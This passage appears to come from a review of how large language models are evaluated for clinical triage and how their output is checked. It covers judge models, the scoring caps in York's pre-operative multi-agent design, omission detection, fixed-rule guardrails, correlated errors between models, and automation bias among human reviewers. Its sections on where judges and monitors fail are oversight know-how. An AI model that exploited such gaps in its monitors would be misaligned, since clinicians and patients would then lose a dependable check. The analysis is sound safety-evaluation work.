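The largest of these tests used 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models from 2025 each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. They then compared the models' grades on a five-level scale with those the emergency doctors had assigned at the time. Exact agreement ranged from 34% to 59%. On average, every model graded patients 0.15 to 0.74 of a level more urgent than the doctors had.

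An average like that can be misleading. The fast version of GPT-5 had the smallest average difference of the seven models but the worst agreement with the doctors after correcting for chance, which suggests that many of its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When the researchers asked the models which patients needed admission, the fast version of GPT-5 picked out fewer than a quarter of those the doctors had admitted.

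The researchers also excluded unusable answers from their scores, such as those naming a clinic that did not exist. These made up 2.1% to 9.6% of cases. DeepSeek had the best agreement on urgency but also the most unusable answers, with 3,794. In a live service, staff would have to sort each of those patients by hand, so excluding them makes the model look more useful than it would be.

Tests on referral letters are closer to clinical referral triage than tests on emergency visits. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,831 real referrals from Portuguese GPs to an eye department. The models sorted the letters into 16 groups by symptom, such as floaters or gradual loss of vision, but did not grade urgency. They matched two ophthalmologists' labels 68.7% of the time on average,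 or 73.4% after the researchers put 957 labelled examples in the prompt. Accuracy stayed low for some of the rarer groups, including sudden loss of vision, which can be an emergency.

Answers were also more consistent between runs with the examples, but consistent answers were often wrong. With the examples, ChatGPT 4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 93.8% of the letters, but its accuracy was 75.8%. Even if every answer it gave for the other letters was wrong, it must have given the same wrong answer three times for at least 18% of the letters, or about 690 of them, and asking it again would not have exposed those errors.

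The researchers gave each system all 3,831 letters as one long list, which a hospital would be unlikely to do. One model's accuracy fell from 73.5% in its first run to 59.3% in its third. With a single list, one failure can affect thousands of results, so the effective sample may be much smaller than the number of letters.

| Test | Cases | Models | Agreement with doctors | Under-triage and over-triage | Same answer in three runs |
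|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | 20 invented referrals | 23 | up to 18 of 20 | both occurred | often, for the best models |
| Paris and colleagues | 100 invented referrals | 5 | 24–41% | figures conflict | no repeat runs reported |
| Cai and colleagues | 50 invented patient questions | 6 | 81–94% | 2.7–8.7% under, 2.7–10.7% over | 78–96% |
| Nedos and colleagues | 39,375 emergency visits | 7 | 34–59% | over-triage on average | no repeat runs reported |
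| Cardoso-Teixeira and colleagues, without examples | 3,831 real referrals | 5 | 66–72% | not graded for urgency | 59–80% |

The agreement figures in the table can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ in the number of categories, the models and the information the doctors had. For example, the Greek doctors saw the patient in person, while the models had only a few lines of text.

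Few referral triage systems have got beyond tests on old records. In the ten studies that Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed, only two research teams tried their software on new referrals as they came in. One did so at the site that had supplied its training data, and the reviewers doubted that this counted as external validation. The other team's software went into live use at a hospital in Chile, where it checked whether referrals qualified for a state health guarantee. None of the three systems that graded urgency got past the prototype stage, and one found only 62% of the most urgent referrals. The review's search ended in February 2024, before any of the current models existed. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) have planned a wider review in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, with searches up to May 2026, but it has no results yet.

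### When the experts disagree

All these scores measure agreement with doctors, and doctors often disagree with each other. In the rheumatology test, all four specialists agreed on the grade for only half of the letters. Any two of them chose the same grade 68% of the time and were within one grade of each other 98% of the time.

Researchers often summarise such figures with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

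kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The rheumatologists' kappa was 0.60, which implies that two of them would have agreed by chance about 22% of the time.

This much disagreement limits how high a score can meaningfully go. If a model graded letters exactly as a fifth rheumatologist would, it would score about 68% against one colleague's grades, and not all of the other 32% would be errors. In the Greek data, the reference for each patient was usually one doctor's grade, so the best model's grade may well have been defensible in some of the 41% of cases where it differed, though the scores alone can't show how many.

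A consensus removes some of this noise, but it makes a fair comparison with people harder. The score of 18 out of 20 isn't directly comparable with the 68%, because the models got credit for either of two grades in eight of the cases, while the 68% counts only exact matches between individual doctors. A like-for-like comparison would score each rheumatologist against a consensus of the other three, under the same rules. Roberts doesn't report those scores but has published the individual grades, so somebody could work them out.

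Misses on letters where all four specialists agreed should also be counted separately, because an overall score treats them the same as misses on borderline letters. A model that grades a borderline letter one step too low makes an error that one of the specialists might have made. Doing the same with a letter that all four called an emergency is a different kind of failure.

Experts can also agree and still be wrong. Roberts cites an earlier rheumatology series in which the urgency grade changed after the consultation in almost half of cases, and about one in six of the truly urgent patients had been under-triaged from the letter. A model that copied those first grades would copy the under-triage. Scoring against what the patient turned out to have is better. One team in the review by Lim Fung and colleagues did this for 88 patients with suspected inflammatory arthritis. On a measure that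 combines missed cases and false alarms, its software scored 0.81 and the clinicians scored 0.79. The margin of error was about 0.08 either way, so the two performed about equally. However, outcomes take months to arrive, and the letter may not have contained enough information for anyone to grade it correctly.

The reference standards differ so much that Foley and colleagues intend to interpret each accuracy figure only in relation to its own study's standard and care pathway. A hospital should do the same, so a published score for eye referrals in Portugal can't go into the safety case for a chest pain clinic in Leeds.

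### What complete cases leave out

Whoever writes a vignette knows the intended grade and tends to include the facts that lead to it. Real letters leave such facts out. A GP may not have asked about weight loss, or may have asked and not written down the answer.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that this prevents the usual tests from detecting one of the main dangers. They are concerned about patients who describe their own symptoms to a model with little or no involvement from a clinician. In their example, a woman reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, which would suggest bleeding around the brain, and the model neither asks about this nor allows for the possibility. A careful doctor with an incomplete history would consider more diagnoses, investigate sooner and put off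 the decision until they had the missing facts.

The cited evidence is worrying. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models recognised that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases when given a full history, and in only 13.8% when given a fifth of one. In a trial with 1,298 members of the public, three older models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the full text, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem themselves.

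A GP writes a referral letter after questioning and examining the patient, so less information should be lost. However, the tests on real letters do little to measure this loss. Cardoso-Teixeira and colleagues excluded records that were incomplete, unreadable or impossible to assign reliably to a group, which are the letters most likely to cause problems in service.

The rheumatology test also required models to choose one of five waiting times, and all 2,760 runs produced a grade. When a letter lacks a crucial fact, though, the right response is often to ring the practice. The test therefore did not reward models for asking when necessary or penalise them for guessing.

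Sivanathan and colleagues want stress tests that deliberately withhold information, vary how much is missing, and score the results by harm, so that a missed catastrophe counts for more than an unnecessary scan. They would penalise over-triage too, because otherwise a model could pass by sending everybody to hospital. A tester could take referral letters about patients who turned out to have cancer, delete the red-flag symptom, and count how often the model grades the letter as routine without raising a query. Deleting a sentence may not produce a letter that a GP would write, so Sivanathan and colleagues also want evidence that simulated cases resemble real ones and that results on them predict results with real patients.

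### Wording that should not matter

Two GPs can describe the same patient in very different styles. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether style changes a model's advice. They produced several versions of each of about 1,900 medical cases. Some changed or removed the patient's gender, while others kept the facts but made the language more emotional or hesitant. Five models and ten doctors then made three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral.

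On the original versions, GPT-4o scored 91.7% against the doctors' majority view, while the doctors averaged 90.5%. GPT-4o scored ten percentage points lower on the versions with emotional language. The doctors' average is probably too high, because their own votes set the correct answer. With three votes on a yes-or-no question, at least two always match the majority.

A rewrite may alter the medical facts, which could make a different answer correct. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority answer had stayed the same. The models' accuracy still fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points, while the doctors' accuracy barely changed. Two versions can differ medically and still lead to the same yes or no, so altered facts could still explain some of the drop, but this result makes that explanation less likely.

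MedGemma, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but lost the least accuracy when the wording changed. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy on cleanly written text could therefore reject the most stable one. The five models are fairly old, and most of the text described patients directly instead of coming from a GP, so the size of the effect in current referral triage is unknown. A tester can easily check it by rewriting letters from the hospital's own archive and seeing which grades change.

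### Fewer errors, worse errors

A change to a system can make it more accurate but its errors more dangerous. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested for this with RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and the researchers counted choosing one of these as a high-risk error. They also counted cases of dangerous overconfidence, in which a model made a high-risk error and mostly gave the same answer when asked repeatedly.

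They ran 34 models under six conditions. In two of the conditions, the model read an explanation written by a clinician who knew the answer. Three used retrieval, in which software looks up reference articles and adds them to the prompt. Standard retrieval does a single search, while agentic retrieval breaks the question into several steps and compiles a report.

| What the model had besides the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
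|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Accuracy and safety often improved together. Standard and agentic retrieval both raised accuracy and reduced high-risk errors compared with the question alone. But when the researchers moved from standard to agentic retrieval, accuracy rose by 2.1 points while high-risk errors also rose, and their share of all wrong answers went from 40% to 47%. The rise in high-risk errors amounts to fewer than two questions in 200, which is weak evidence on its own. The rise in dangerous overconfidence, from 5.7% to 8.0%, is clearer.

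The models also tended to make dangerous errors on the same questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk option when given only the question. When the researchers combined models in threes and took a majority vote, all three members chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. The models' confidence was little help in detecting high-risk errors, since it averaged 88% on those errors and 95% on correct answers.

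Answering multiple-choice radiology questions is very different from grading referral letters, so these rates should not be applied to triage, but a hospital can use the same method. Before testing, clinicians can mark which wrong grades would be dangerous for each letter, and the hospital can then compare versions of its system by those errors. In the radiology results, a hospital choosing by accuracy alone would pick agentic retrieval over standard retrieval and get slightly more dangerous errors.

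### The case for automating triage

Roberts takes a favourable view of much of this evidence. Triage takes specialists' time without treating anybody, and the specialists who do it are only moderately consistent. Other studies that Roberts cites, some from outside rheumatology, found that clinicians disagree on about a third of identical referrals and that training doesn't help much. On this view, a model only needs to match the specialists. Unlike a consultant, a model also doesn't get tired, and an auditor can rerun it on the same letter as often as needed.

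The best models matched a specialist consensus on most of the rheumatology letters. Several models recognised every urological emergency they were given, and GPT-4o performed as well as doctors on plainly written cases.

Roberts concludes that automation is technically feasible, and asks for a trial on consecutive real referrals before any clinical use. After that, Roberts recommends that the system lean towards over-triage, that clinicians review the most urgent categories, and that the service audit under-triage continuously. Clinicians who review only the urgent categories will never see the letter of an urgent patient whom the model has graded as routine. To find these patients, the audit would have to sample the routine queue, and sample it heavily if misses are rare.

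### Failing a test and passing one

A small test can show that a model is bad much more easily than it can show that it is good. If a model misses five of 20 urgent letters, its true miss rate is almost certainly above 10%, and the hospital can reject it after an afternoon's work. Missing none of the 20 would be much weaker evidence that the model is good. It therefore makes sense to eliminate candidates with a few dozen difficult letters before paying experts to grade thousands. The remaining models then need testing on new letters, because some will have passed by luck. A rejection also applies only to the model with that particular prompt, as the weaker models in the rheumatology test showed.

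Written cases can also show how a model goes wrong. One urology vignette described a 58-year-old with diabetes who had a slight fever and numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly. Cai and colleagues report that Claude partly blamed the numbness on diabetic nerve damage and advised a routine appointment that day or the next. The model used a known condition to explain away a new symptom, and it may do the same with a referral that attributes weight loss to a diet. The hospital can add this error to its list of hazards and write more test letters to check for it.

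None of these tests can measure the rate of harm in service, partly because their mix of cases is artificial. In the urology test, ChatGPT recommended emergency care for all of the emergencies and for 4% of the other cases. Because half of the vignettes were emergencies, 96% of its emergency recommendations were right. If only 5% of patients had an emergency, 57% of those recommendations would be right, and staff might soon take the model's warnings less seriously.

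Harm also depends on what happens after the grade, including whether a clerk or GP queries it and how quickly the patient gets worse. Old records can't show what would have happened after the model's grades either, because the patients in them waited according to grades that people gave.

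## Using models and fixed rules to check a model's output

A short-staffed hospital can't have a person check everything a model writes, but software can do some of the checking. A second language model can score or check the first model's output, a method called LLM-as-judge. A program can also apply a fixed rule, for example by searching a record for a named drug. Either kind of check supports a safety case only to the extent that it catches the first model's errors.

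### York's pre-operative clinic

Clegg and colleagues built an example system that uses a language model as a judge. The system produces the risk brief that clinic staff normally write from a patient's record before an operation under general anaesthetic. Each agent in it is a language model with instructions for one role. A surgeon agent proposes an operation. An anaesthetist agent reads the record, writes a risk brief and chooses which specialist agents to consult, such as cardiology or respiratory medicine. Each specialist agent writes its own brief and copies out the passages of the record that support it. An adjudicator agent then compares the anaesthetist agent's brief with each specialist agent's brief and scores how well they agree.

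The hazard in the example is past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can make the high oxygen levels used in a general anaesthetic fatal. The treatment is easy to miss in a patient's record because it may be long past and unrelated to the present operation.

Clegg and colleagues say the scenario is imaginary and doesn't mirror clinical practice. They report no error rates, because these would depend on the model, so the paper doesn't show how often the adjudicator would catch a missing fact. A real version would count as a medical device and need a full safety audit. The case study is useful because it describes the scoring in enough detail for a reader to work out how it could fail.

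### How the score works

The adjudicator gives a mark between 0 and 1 on each of five measures:

- Coverage is the share of the specialist agent's risks that also appear in the anaesthetist agent's brief.
- Critical items depend on quality gates, which are fixed rules naming an item that the brief must handle correctly. One gate for kidney patients requires the team to delay surgery or correct the problem first if blood potassium is 6.0 or higher.
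- Correctness and specificity fall if the brief contradicts the evidence or is vague.
- Prioritisation compares the order in which the two briefs rank the risks.
- Actionability compares the recommended actions. "Monitor potassium" scores lower than an instruction to delay surgery above a stated level.

The weighted marks add up to a score out of 100. A score of 90 or more is graded high, 70 to 89 medium, 40 to 69 low, and anything less very low. A major miss occurs when the evidence supports a critical gate but the anaesthetist agent's brief leaves the item out. One major miss caps the critical-items mark at 0.40 and the total at 69, and triggers human review. Several major misses cap the critical-items mark at 0.20.

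Suppose the respiratory agent lists ten risks, including bleomycin, and the hospital has written a gate for bleomycin. The anaesthetist agent's brief omits bleomycin but covers the other nine risks and gets full marks on everything else.

| Measure | Weight | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 0.90 | 27 |
| Critical items | 30% | 0.40 | 12 |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | 1.00 | 20 |
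| Prioritisation | 10% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Actionability | 10% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Total before the cap | 100% | | 79 |

Without the cap, a brief that could lead to the patient's death would get a medium grade. The cap lowers the total to 69, which makes the grade low and sends the case to a person. The weights alone could not do this, because a brief with zero for critical items and full marks elsewhere would score 70, which is still medium. All the protection against a major miss therefore comes from the gate and its cap, and a hospital could have the gate alert a person directly without calculating an average.

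The gate works only if one of the agents has found the bleomycin. The adjudicator's listed inputs are the gates, the two briefs and the passages the agents copied out. If both agents overlook the old bleomycin chemotherapy, the adjudicator has no evidence that the gate applies. The briefs may then agree on everything, the score can be 100, and nobody is alerted. Letting the anaesthetist agent choose the specialists may make this more likely, because an agent that has overlooked the bleomycin has less reason to consult the respiratory agent.

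### What the score leaves to the model

Clegg and colleagues raise many objections to their own metric, starting with the arithmetic. When they asked the model how it worked out coverage, it gave the formula as matched items divided by the specialist's items, but the prompt it had written for the adjudicator did not include that formula. Even with the formula in the prompt, a language model may predict a plausible number instead of doing the division, so they would want ordinary program code to do it.

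The paper also calls coverage a Jaccard index, which is a different calculation. A Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. If the specialist agent lists ten risks and the anaesthetist agent matches eight and adds five of its own, the paper's coverage formula gives 0.8 and the Jaccard index gives 0.53. No one can check the calculations until it is clear which measure is meant.

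Code can calculate the share of items that match, such as eight out of ten, but something has to decide whether each item matches, and medical records use several names for the same thing. A fixed vocabulary would control what the agents write but not what doctors have already written in the record. A list of synonyms would help, but the hospital would have to show by testing that the model uses it across the full range of records.

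The prompt also doesn't specify how much the adjudicator should "penalise" inaccuracies, or whether it should penalise a dangerous inaccuracy more than a trivial one. It doesn't define "factually supported" either. The model still produces a score, which goes into the grade. Asking the model to explain its score doesn't solve this, because the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the score.

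Deductions for vagueness can cause unnecessary reviews. A brief that reports "low oxygen" loses marks if the record gives a saturation of 88%, although an anaesthetist would know what the phrase means for the operation. A brief can also earn full marks for specificity on the risks it names while omitting the most dangerous one. Any weighted average can let a high mark on something minor offset a serious fault. Clegg and colleagues therefore want a stated reason for each weight, and an argument that a high mark on one measure cannot undermine the safety of the whole judgment.

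Keeping the list of gates short made the specialist agents' briefs much more consistent, but cutting a gate also removes the protection it provided.

### Facts missing from the output

A judge can check a statement's accuracy by looking for support in the source, but to find an omission it has to work out what the output should have included.

Estimates of the share of models' errors that are omissions vary widely. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. The researchers used language models to propose errors and then to try to refute them. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, and 23.1% of the surviving errors were omissions. In other audits that the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Differences in the review standard could explain much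 of that gap. When the researchers changed only the review instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of proposed errors that the reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that uses a reviewing model to measure its error rate should therefore report that model's instructions along with the rate.

A hand count by researchers with ties to a vendor found invented content in 1.47% of sentences in model-written notes and omissions in 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that 6.8% of model-written summaries at a Dutch hospital scored low for completeness. Clinicians also omit information. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the model's summary of a simulated GP record to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the model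 had not left out important information.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by the scribe audit team, used 500 purpose-built pairs of notes to test whether judges can detect omissions. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. The eight judge designs differed in what the judge had to check, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges gave the faulty note the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

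In practice, a judge is given one note and no correct version to compare it with. The researchers had more success when they made the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, rather than asking it whether anything was missing.

| Type of check | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
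| Average of eight scores for accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps to list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best of these misses nearly two-thirds of the omissions. If 50 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the single prompt would flag about 77 notes, including 18 of those 50, and pass the other 32 as complete. Neither method could reliably detect when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. The researchers chose the cut-offs for these two methods after seeing results, so the figures may slightly overstate how well they work.

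Judges might do better than the first two rows suggest. The eight designs did not let the model reason before answering. A model from a second family, which could reason first, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the correct ones. The researchers work at Composo, which runs a judge of this kind, so they had no obvious reason to make judges look bad.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) got similar results on a different task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, they asked three models whether answers to patients' medical questions left out anything important for safety. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so using a model as a judge would have saved them almost no work. Giving the models examples made them call more answers incomplete but did not make them better at identifying which ones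 were. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician noticed missing advice about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model cited missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The three models were not the strongest available, and newer ones may do better.

Judges are more promising for checking a triage grade than a summary. Clegg and colleagues observe that most reports of judges performing adequately in safety-critical settings concern classification, where omission isn't a risk. A judge could read the original letter and decide whether "routine" is a reasonable grade. But if the clinic works from the model's summary, somebody still has to check the summary for omissions.

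### Fixed rules

York's quality gates depend on the agents to find the evidence and on the adjudicator to apply the rule, even though they resemble fixed rules. An ordinary program can instead compare the output with the source text directly. Hakim, Painter and colleagues tested such checks, known as guardrails, on a model that translated Japanese reports of drug side effects into English (*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports*, July 2025). The model was small by current standards, and experts found errors in drug names in 59% of 210 translations.

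The researchers distinguish hard guardrails, which give a definite yes or no, from soft ones, which estimate how likely an error is. Their hard guardrail used a dictionary to find drug names in both texts and flagged any name that appeared in only one, so it could detect both invented and omitted drugs. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name the experts had identified as invented.

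Twenty cases are too few to show a miss rate below about 14%, but engineers can read a rule and work out where it will fail. This rule misses a misspelled drug name if the translation also spells the name correctly elsewhere, because the program finds the correct spelling. The rule was also less suited to side effects than to drugs. Many side effects had no match even in translations by people, perhaps because their names contain more ordinary words.

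One of the soft guardrails used the model's uncertainty about each word, on the assumption that uncertainty would be higher where the model had made a mistake. But clinically accurate translations had higher uncertainty on average than inaccurate ones. A company that sent only the uncertain translations to a reviewer might therefore have let the worse ones through unchecked.

A program could search every surgical patient's record for bleomycin, its brand names, and the abbreviations BEP and ABVD, which stand for drug combinations that include it. It could then alert the anaesthetist without relying on a model to detect the treatment. It would also raise an alarm for a patient who was offered bleomycin and refused it, but an anaesthetist could resolve that quickly. A more serious problem is that the program would miss treatment recorded only as "chemotherapy, 1998" or in a scanned letter it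 can't read.

Rules are harder to write for referral letters than for access schedules, where a program can easily check room numbers and times. A GP may describe weight loss by saying that a man's trousers no longer fit, and no list will contain every such phrase.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Adding a second model as a judge helps most if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model omits a critical fact from 1% of its briefs and the judge misses 20% of critical omissions. If the two fail independently, 0.2% of briefs get through with a critical omission. But if the judge misses 70% of the omissions that the first model actually makes, the figure is 0.7%. Testers who remove facts from briefs themselves could measure the 20% miss rate without discovering that the judge misses 70% of the model's own omissions.

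This concern is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system combines their outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Knight and Leveson tested this approach in 1986 and found that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault caused most of the shared failures. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

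Programs written by language models do not fail independently either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining three or five programs gave about 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent.

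*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models. A hospital that buys two of the best models may therefore get fewer errors, but the models may share more of those that remain. The study also used one model's answers to mark the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, because wrong answers that matched its own were counted as correct.

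More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

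Correlation also limits the value of adding more judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that there was almost no benefit in going beyond five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains why such a ceiling exists. By a standard formula, if every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

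n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 and a thousand are worth about 2.6.

None of these tests used patients' records, so a hospital can't use their figures directly in a safety case for a pre-operative clinic. But the results do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that two models will fail independently. The hospital would have to collect real omissions by the first model and count how many the judge catches.

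A second model can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites a reply by Hatton, who argued that multiple versions can make a system usefully more reliable even when their failures are not independent. Disagreement between models is also more informative than agreement. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. If every disagreement went to a person, at most the remaining 1.6% would get a wrong answer without anyone being alerted, whereas a majority vote discards the dissenting answers. With 15 models, however, that person might have to review a large share of the questions. York's design also sends disagreements to a person, although how well people handle them is a separate question.

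### Checking at scale

The main argument for judges is that human review quickly becomes a bottleneck, and Clegg and colleagues note that people promote judges as the only way to scale up systems of agents. In the invented referral service with 50,000 letters a year, spending three minutes on each letter would take 2,500 hours. A judge could check every letter, and one that caught a third of the omissions would be better than no check. But it would be a poor replacement for a nurse who used to read the letters, unless tests showed that she would have caught no more.

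Clegg and colleagues accept that human review is a bottleneck, but they don't think this lowers the standard of evidence. Before a judge's verdict can count towards a safety case, they want explicit instructions for calculating each score, evidence that a reviewer can trace back to the source, and proof that the calculation is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same result). Being able to read many letters doesn't make up for failing to meet that standard, and a judge that decides for itself whether a statement is "factually supported" fails to meet it.

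Fixed rules can also run on every record at very little cost. For a hazard that clinicians can name in advance, such as bleomycin, a hospital should write the rule first and use a judge as an additional check. Judges are more useful for errors that a list of words can't capture, but it is also hardest to show that a judge works on those errors.

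## Experiments on human review of model output

York's design calls in a person when a brief omits a critical item, and many other automated checks also end in human review. The protection this gives depends on the share of the model's dangerous errors that the reviewer corrects. Researchers have started to measure that share, often by giving clinicians advice the researchers know is wrong.

### Where to put the reviewer

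A hospital can have a nurse approve every grade before the clerk books from it. This can stop an error before it does harm if she reads the letter as well as the model's output. At three minutes each, 10,000 letters take her 500 hours. If managers allow only 30 seconds a letter, she will have time to read only the grade and perhaps a summary. She also has to stay alert through long runs of correct grades. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot else to think about.

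Alternatively, the nurse sees only the cases that software flags. She then has time to read each letter properly and look up the patient's record. Nobody reads the other letters, so this arrangement depends on the software flagging the errors.

The hospital can also let the grades stand and have an auditor read a sample afterwards. The auditor can work slowly and may know the eventual diagnosis, but if the audit happens three weeks later, a wrongly graded patient has already waited three weeks. Audits are better at revealing failures that staff can't see from individual cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time,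 so they couldn't judge how often the alarm was wrong overall.

At a nuclear site, a crew may enter a room minutes after a schedule changes, so a later audit can't protect them. Someone has to approve the change first, with access to the current work plan and the latest dose survey.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into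 the recommendations for three of the cases. This group's top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

The gap on the three flawed cases alone was probably wider, about 37 points if the groups did equally well on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may be even larger. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the trial doesn't show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. As Sánchez points out, it also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

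A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. Sánchez describes a larger effect in a mammography study, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to routine work.

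A model that grades an urgent letter as routine produces no alert. The closest parallel is an experiment with ten NHS breast-screening readers, also in Sánchez's review. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI's prompts. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people may search less carefully where software has flagged nothing.

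Reviewers can agree with a wrong answer without deferring to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. The software produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the vendor. But the 38.8% matters for a safety case because it reflects common-cause failure between the model and the person checking it. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake unaided can't correct it, however alert they are.

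People also defer to each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A nurse who checks a consultant's grades is presumably vulnerable in the same way, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its existing second checks are free of deference.

Some results are more favourable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an image model. The model's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the paper reports that in 12 of these a pathologist made a harm-causing error by adopting the wrong answer. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those where the model was wrong. A safety case needs the 10% figure, because the share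 of all observations will be small for any model that is rarely wrong.

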